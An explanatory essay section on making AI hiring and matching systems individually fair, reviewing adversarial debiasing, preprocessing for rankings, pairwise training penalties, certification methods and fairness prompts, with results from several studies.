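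Passing a paired test doesn't establish the Lipschitz condition for people who differ in other ways, because checking that requires a similarity metric. Nor does it rule out discrimination through proxies, as Barach's census experiment shows. Before any correction, the model accepted women at 7.8 per cent of the rate for men. Barach then replaced every decision that depended on sex, race or age group with the decision the person would have received at the common baseline. After this change, two people who differ only in those attributes always get the same decision, so the exact pair condition holds and a paired test would find no difference. Yet women's acceptance rate rose only to 44.9 per cent of men's, far below the 80 per cent in the four-fifths rule. For non-white people compared with white people, the ratio rose from 38.6 to 58.2 per cent. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual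 bias audits of automated hiring tools, in which auditors report such ratios.

Barach attributes the gap to features such as education and weekly working hours, which are correlated with the protected attributes. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether those features should count. His method, which he presents as needing no similarity metric, requires someone to first sort the features into "merit" and "protected", and that is a decision about who is similar. If an auditor moved working hours to the protected list because they thought long hours mainly reflected who looks after the children at home, the same model could fail a test it had passed.

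## Can a text-based matching system be made to comply?

Developers can make matching software much less sensitive to gender, but usually only to the signs of gender they anticipated. They can change the embedding, the candidates' data, the training objective or the prompt, and can sometimes prove that the finished software treats an applicant like all similar applicants. Most of these methods aim for equal group rates or the pair condition. Those that come closer to the Lipschitz condition need a similarity rule first, and researchers have mostly tested them on tabular data or on tasks other than hiring.

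### Removing gender from the embedding

Adversarial training tries to produce an embedding that is useful for matching but useless for guessing gender. An encoder turns each CV's embedding into a new one. One network uses the new embedding for the real task, such as predicting suitability, and a second network, the adversary, uses it to predict gender. The adversary learns to predict gender as well as it can, while the encoder learns to minimise

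task error − λ × the adversary's error,

where λ is the weight given to hiding gender.

Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, tried this with 900,000 CVs and 12 million job adverts from DPG Recruitment, after removing names and contact details. As a simpler alternative, they replaced words such as "she" and "woman" with neutral ones. They then matched each of 10,000 CVs with the nearest advert and compared the salaries offered.

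| | Original embeddings | Gendered words replaced | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for predicting gender | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Share of jobseekers' chosen industries that a classifier found | 37% | 38% | 21% |
| Women's shortfall in average annual salary | €1,680 | €1,900 | €180 |
| Women's shortfall in median hourly pay | €0.22 | €0.67 | €0.33 |

Adversarial training nearly closed the gap in average salary, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. But the gap in median pay grew, and the gap between men and women widened in five of the 21 industries. The classifier also found far fewer of the industries that people wanted to work in, which suggests that the new embeddings had lost information about their careers. The salary test can't detect that loss, because matching people with adverts at random would also close the salary gap.

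A more recent comparison, *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested nine embedding models on 24,000 artificial candidate profiles. The researchers trained on scores with a built-in bias against women, because real employers rarely have unbiased records to learn from. They then used a set of unbiased scores to check how many of the 100 best candidates the software had put in its own top 100. Averaged over the nine models, the results were:

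| Biographies | Training | Women per man in the top 100 | Best women found | Best men found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0.28 | 40% | 93% |
| Original | Adversarial | 0.55 | 61% | 91% |
| Explicit gender removed | Ordinary | 0.75 | 66% | 82% |
| Explicit gender removed | Adversarial | 0.76 | 69% | 88% |

Deleting names, pronouns and titles helped women more than adversarial training did. Combining the two methods found more of the best candidates but barely changed the average balance between men and women, and the effect varied widely by model. Adding adversarial training lowered the ratio from 0.92 to 0.67 with the smaller of two OpenAI models, but raised it from 0.67 to 0.89 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. An employer would therefore have to test the model it uses. Real CVs also contain more varied clues than these artificial ones.

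Both studies measured group results, which adversarial training is meant to equalize. If even the best possible adversary can only guess gender from the new embeddings, they have the same distribution for men and women, and so does any score that depends on them alone. This is statistical parity, and it can conflict with the pair condition. Suppose the men who apply have two more years' experience on average. An embedding that records experience accurately then reveals something about gender, so the encoder must blur or shift experience, for example by representing a woman's eight years like a man's ten. After that shift, changing the signs of gender on a CV would change its score.

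### Rewriting candidates' data before ranking

Rus, Yates and de Rijke, in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, compared three methods that change the data before a ranking model learns from it:

- CIF-Rank uses a causal model to estimate how gender affects candidates' features and scores. It then shifts the data to what it would be if everybody belonged to the same group. The calculation resembles counterfactual fairness, but the aim is group fairness.
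- LFR describes each candidate as a mixture of a few typical candidates, or prototypes. It makes a random man and a random woman equally likely to match each prototype, while keeping the description close to the original data. It aims at both group and individual fairness.
- iFair also uses prototypes, but tries to keep the distance between any two candidates the same as before, with gender left out of the original distance. This is the closest of the three to fairness through awareness, though it only encourages similar treatment and doesn't guarantee it.

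The researchers tested the methods on online biographies from *Bias in Bios*, which cover 28 occupations, and on profiles from the professional network XING, which cover 44. For the biographies, the original ranking ordered people by the cosine similarity between their text and the name of the occupation.

| Method | Underrepresented gender in top ten, biographies | The same, XING | Ranking quality, biographies | The same, XING |
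|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| CIF-Rank | 22% | 32% | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| LFR | 26% | 32% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| iFair | 27% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The gains were modest and uneven. LFR helped the underrepresented gender in 20 of the 28 occupations in the biographies and hurt it in seven. On XING, iFair increased the majority gender's share in 20 occupations and the underrepresented gender's share in only 14. With iFair, ranking quality rose on one dataset and fell on the other, so the experiment doesn't settle how iFair affects it. For comparison, a method that reserves places in the list raised the underrepresented gender's share to 33 per cent for the biographies and 38 per cent for XING.

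Rus and her co-authors also checked a version of the Lipschitz condition, which requires the difference in two candidates' exposure to readers to stay within the distance between their features. The result barely changed from one method to another. It was 0.72 for the biographies under every method and 0.85 or 0.86 for XING, on a scale where 1 is best.

That check depends on the features used to calculate the distance. For the biographies, these were the length of the text, its number of words, and how often it named the occupation. By this metric, two surgeons are alike if their biographies are equally long and use the word "surgeon" equally often. Even perfect compliance would be weak evidence that equally good surgeons get equal attention. If women write shorter biographies, preserving the distances keeps women close to other women and away from men.

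### Training on pairs

Software that returns a score can learn the pair condition directly. The developer makes a second version x′ of each CV x, with the signs of gender changed, and trains the software to minimise

prediction error + λ × |s(x) − s(x′)|,

where s is the score. Dorner and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to make their toxicity classifier more consistent. With a similarity metric, a developer could go further and compare any two candidates, penalising only the excess, max(0, |s(x) − s(x′)| − d(x, x′)). This would target the Lipschitz condition itself.

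It is harder to define a penalty for a language model that answers in sentences, because two answers can use different words and give the same advice. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, began by showing why ordinary training doesn't solve the problem. A developer usually has the model write several answers to a prompt. A separate reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In GRPO, a common version of this method, the training signal for answer i is

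(rᵢ − average reward for the prompt) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards for the prompt.

Rewards of 3, 5 and 7 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 13, 15 and 17. The method never compares answers about a woman with answers about a man, so it does not require them to be equally good.

The reward model can also make the two sets of answers differ more. Demir and colleagues took answers with no gendered or racial wording and scored each one twice, changing only the gender or race of the person in the prompt. The same answer scored about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a man instead of a woman, or a white person instead of a Black person. A constant preference like this cancels out in GRPO. But answers also scored higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.15 points for gender and 0.09 for race. This bonus doesn't cancel out, so training rewards the model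 for tailoring its answers to the person's group.

Their remedy compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let x be a prompt about a woman and x′ the same prompt about a man, let y and y′ be the model's answers to each, and let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to prompt x. A rule τ swaps words such as "she" and "he" in an answer. The training objective adds the penalty

½ (average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½ (average r(x′, y′) − average r(x′, τ(y)))².

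Suppose that under the woman's prompt, the reward model gives the answers written for her an average score of 6, and the answers written for the man, reworded to refer to a woman, an average of 8. Both sets were scored under the same prompt, so higher scores for prompts about men can't explain the gap. The man must have received answers that are better by the reward model's standard. Training then adjusts the probabilities of the answers to narrow the gap.

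Demir and colleagues tested this on a small language model, using pairs of everyday requests where they thought gender or race should make no difference. Ordinary reward training made the model more helpful but also more sensitive to both attributes. The new penalty kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Three other language models also rated it best for giving both groups the same advice in the same tone, though their ratings agreed only moderately.

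The penalty slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it. In another run, the researchers mixed in requests for which gender or race does matter, such as one for notable female filmmakers. The gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, was then as large at the end of the run as it was under ordinary training.

They also tried penalising differences in the model's next-word predictions, which worked well on yes-or-no questions but less well on longer answers. When asked about the role of a female change management executive, the model made promoting gender inclusion a large part of her job, but it gave a male executive no such duty. The two answers began similarly and then diverged, because small differences in each prediction can add up over a long text.

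The better penalty can still miss unequal treatment because it compares average rewards, not the advice itself. If a careers adviser built on such a model recommended engineering to men and nursing to women, and the reward model scored both answers equally, the penalty would be zero. Demir and colleagues didn't test CV matching, where the scores of two versions are easier to compare.

### Proving compliance

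A paired test checks some of the possible changes to an applicant's record. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to check all of them at once, including untested combinations. Someone must first write a rule for which applicants count as similar. For example, two applicants might count as similar if they match in every category except possibly gender and their experience differs by no more than a year.

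If Anna has eight years' experience, everyone with seven to nine years and the same categories is similar to her, whatever their gender. The certificate for Anna then takes two steps:

1. The party that holds her data turns her record into a list of numbers, z. It calculates the largest amount, ε, by which any number in that list could differ for a similar applicant.
2. The employer proves that its classifier gives the same decision for every list whose numbers are all within ε of Anna's.

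There are infinitely many such lists, so both steps use mixed-integer linear programming to find the worst case. If the second step succeeds, no similar applicant can get a different decision. The employer needs only z and ε, not the similarity rule. Dwork and colleagues proposed a similar division between data owner and vendor, which has the same weakness if the data owner ignores the rule.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained the encoder to place similar people close together, which makes certificates easier to obtain. The results below are for rules that allow both changes to certain categories and small numerical differences.

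| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, new method | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| German (credit) | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Crime (US communities) | 6.2% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

When the rule allowed only categories to change, which is essentially the pair condition, the method certified every case in four of six datasets, with little or no loss of accuracy.

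Once the rule also covers small numerical differences, any classifier with a cut-off will leave some people without a certificate. If the cut-off is seven and a half years' experience, Anna passes with eight but a similar applicant with seven doesn't, so Anna can't get a certificate. The same problem arose with the 21 applicants in a line. The certificate also guarantees less than the Lipschitz condition, because the rule classes people only as similar or not similar and doesn't limit how differently the classifier treats people who aren't similar.

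The text of a CV has no separate field for gender, so somebody has to define every version of it that counts as similar. Lists of interchangeable words are never complete, and they also pair texts that shouldn't count as similar. Dorner and colleagues give the example of "white house" becoming "black house", and point out that "It is so old" and "It is so gay" differ by one word but don't deserve the same treatment from a moderator.

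*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) used a generative model to define the set of similar people in photographs, and reports up to 90 per cent more certified fairness with no significant loss of usefulness. A language model could perhaps do the same for CVs. But the *PNAS* study found that language models write men's and women's CVs differently, so the set of "similar" CVs might reflect the model's stereotypes.

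The size of language models is the other difficulty. In their main experiments, Ruoss and colleagues certified encoders with at most one hidden layer of 20 units. They report that the method scales to larger networks, but language models are far larger still. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain that exact methods need access to a model's internals and lose precision as models grow. They therefore estimate the probability that a model responds without bias. They randomly draw sets of prompts, where the prompts in each set differ only in the group they mention, and use a separate program to check the answers for bias.

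If 50 such sets produced no bias, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased response would run from 93 to 100 per cent. An employer could get this kind of certificate for matching software without access to its internal workings. But the certificate would apply only to CVs drawn in the same way as the sample, and it would not guarantee an unbiased response for any particular applicant.

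### Asking for fairness in the prompt

An employer that uses someone else's language model may be able to change only the instructions. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) wrote the Lipschitz condition as instructions in a prompt. They used embeddings to pair each question in a medical exam with the question most similar to it, and gave the model both at once. The prompt told the model to identify the decisive clinical facts, score each possible answer, give similar cases similar scores, and ignore attributes such as age or race unless they mattered medically.

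On 1,273 exam questions, the share of correct answers rose from 68 to 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues didn't test hiring or measure whether similar cases got similar scores, and they say the results are not always stable. The experiment also doesn't show that the fairness instruction caused the improvement, because the model had two other advantages that it didn't have with the standard prompt. It saw a related question beside each one, and it reviewed any question that appeared in two pairs and got different answers.

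Nothing guarantees that a model will follow such an instruction, and in hiring, following it could do harm. If embeddings are used to pair candidates, Maria might be paired with Joan, the nurse with the expired licence. A model that tries to keep their scores close could give Joan too much credit or Maria too little. The prompt allows different answers when there is a clear clinical conflict. An employer could make a similar exception for licences, but would then need to list the differences that matter for each job. A candidate's score could also depend on which other CV was nearest to hers.

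### What the designers left out

None of these methods can correct the similarity rule it is given. Ruoss and colleagues warn that even a careful regulator may unconsciously build bias into the rule, and a certificate would then prove that the software follows a biased rule. The rule also covers only the signals its designers included. In training, Demir and colleagues change "she" to "he" but leave names alone, so their penalty never directly compares an answer for Anna with one for Adam.

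Making software ignore one signal can increase its reliance on another. Suppose 50 men and 50 equally qualified women apply to a firm whose past recruiters scored women 5 points lower than men. Software trained on those scores learns to deduct 5 points for "she". The developer then trains it to ignore pronouns. If ten of the women and none of the men mention a women's engineering society, and the CVs contain no other sign of gender, the software can learn to deduct points for mentioning the society instead.

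The most accurate prediction of the old scores now deducts 5 points from every CV that mentions the society and about 2.2 points from each of the other 90, because 40 of those 90 people are women. The 40 women who don't mention the society now score the same as the men, but the ten who do score about 2.8 points lower. Changing the pronouns on any CV doesn't change its score.
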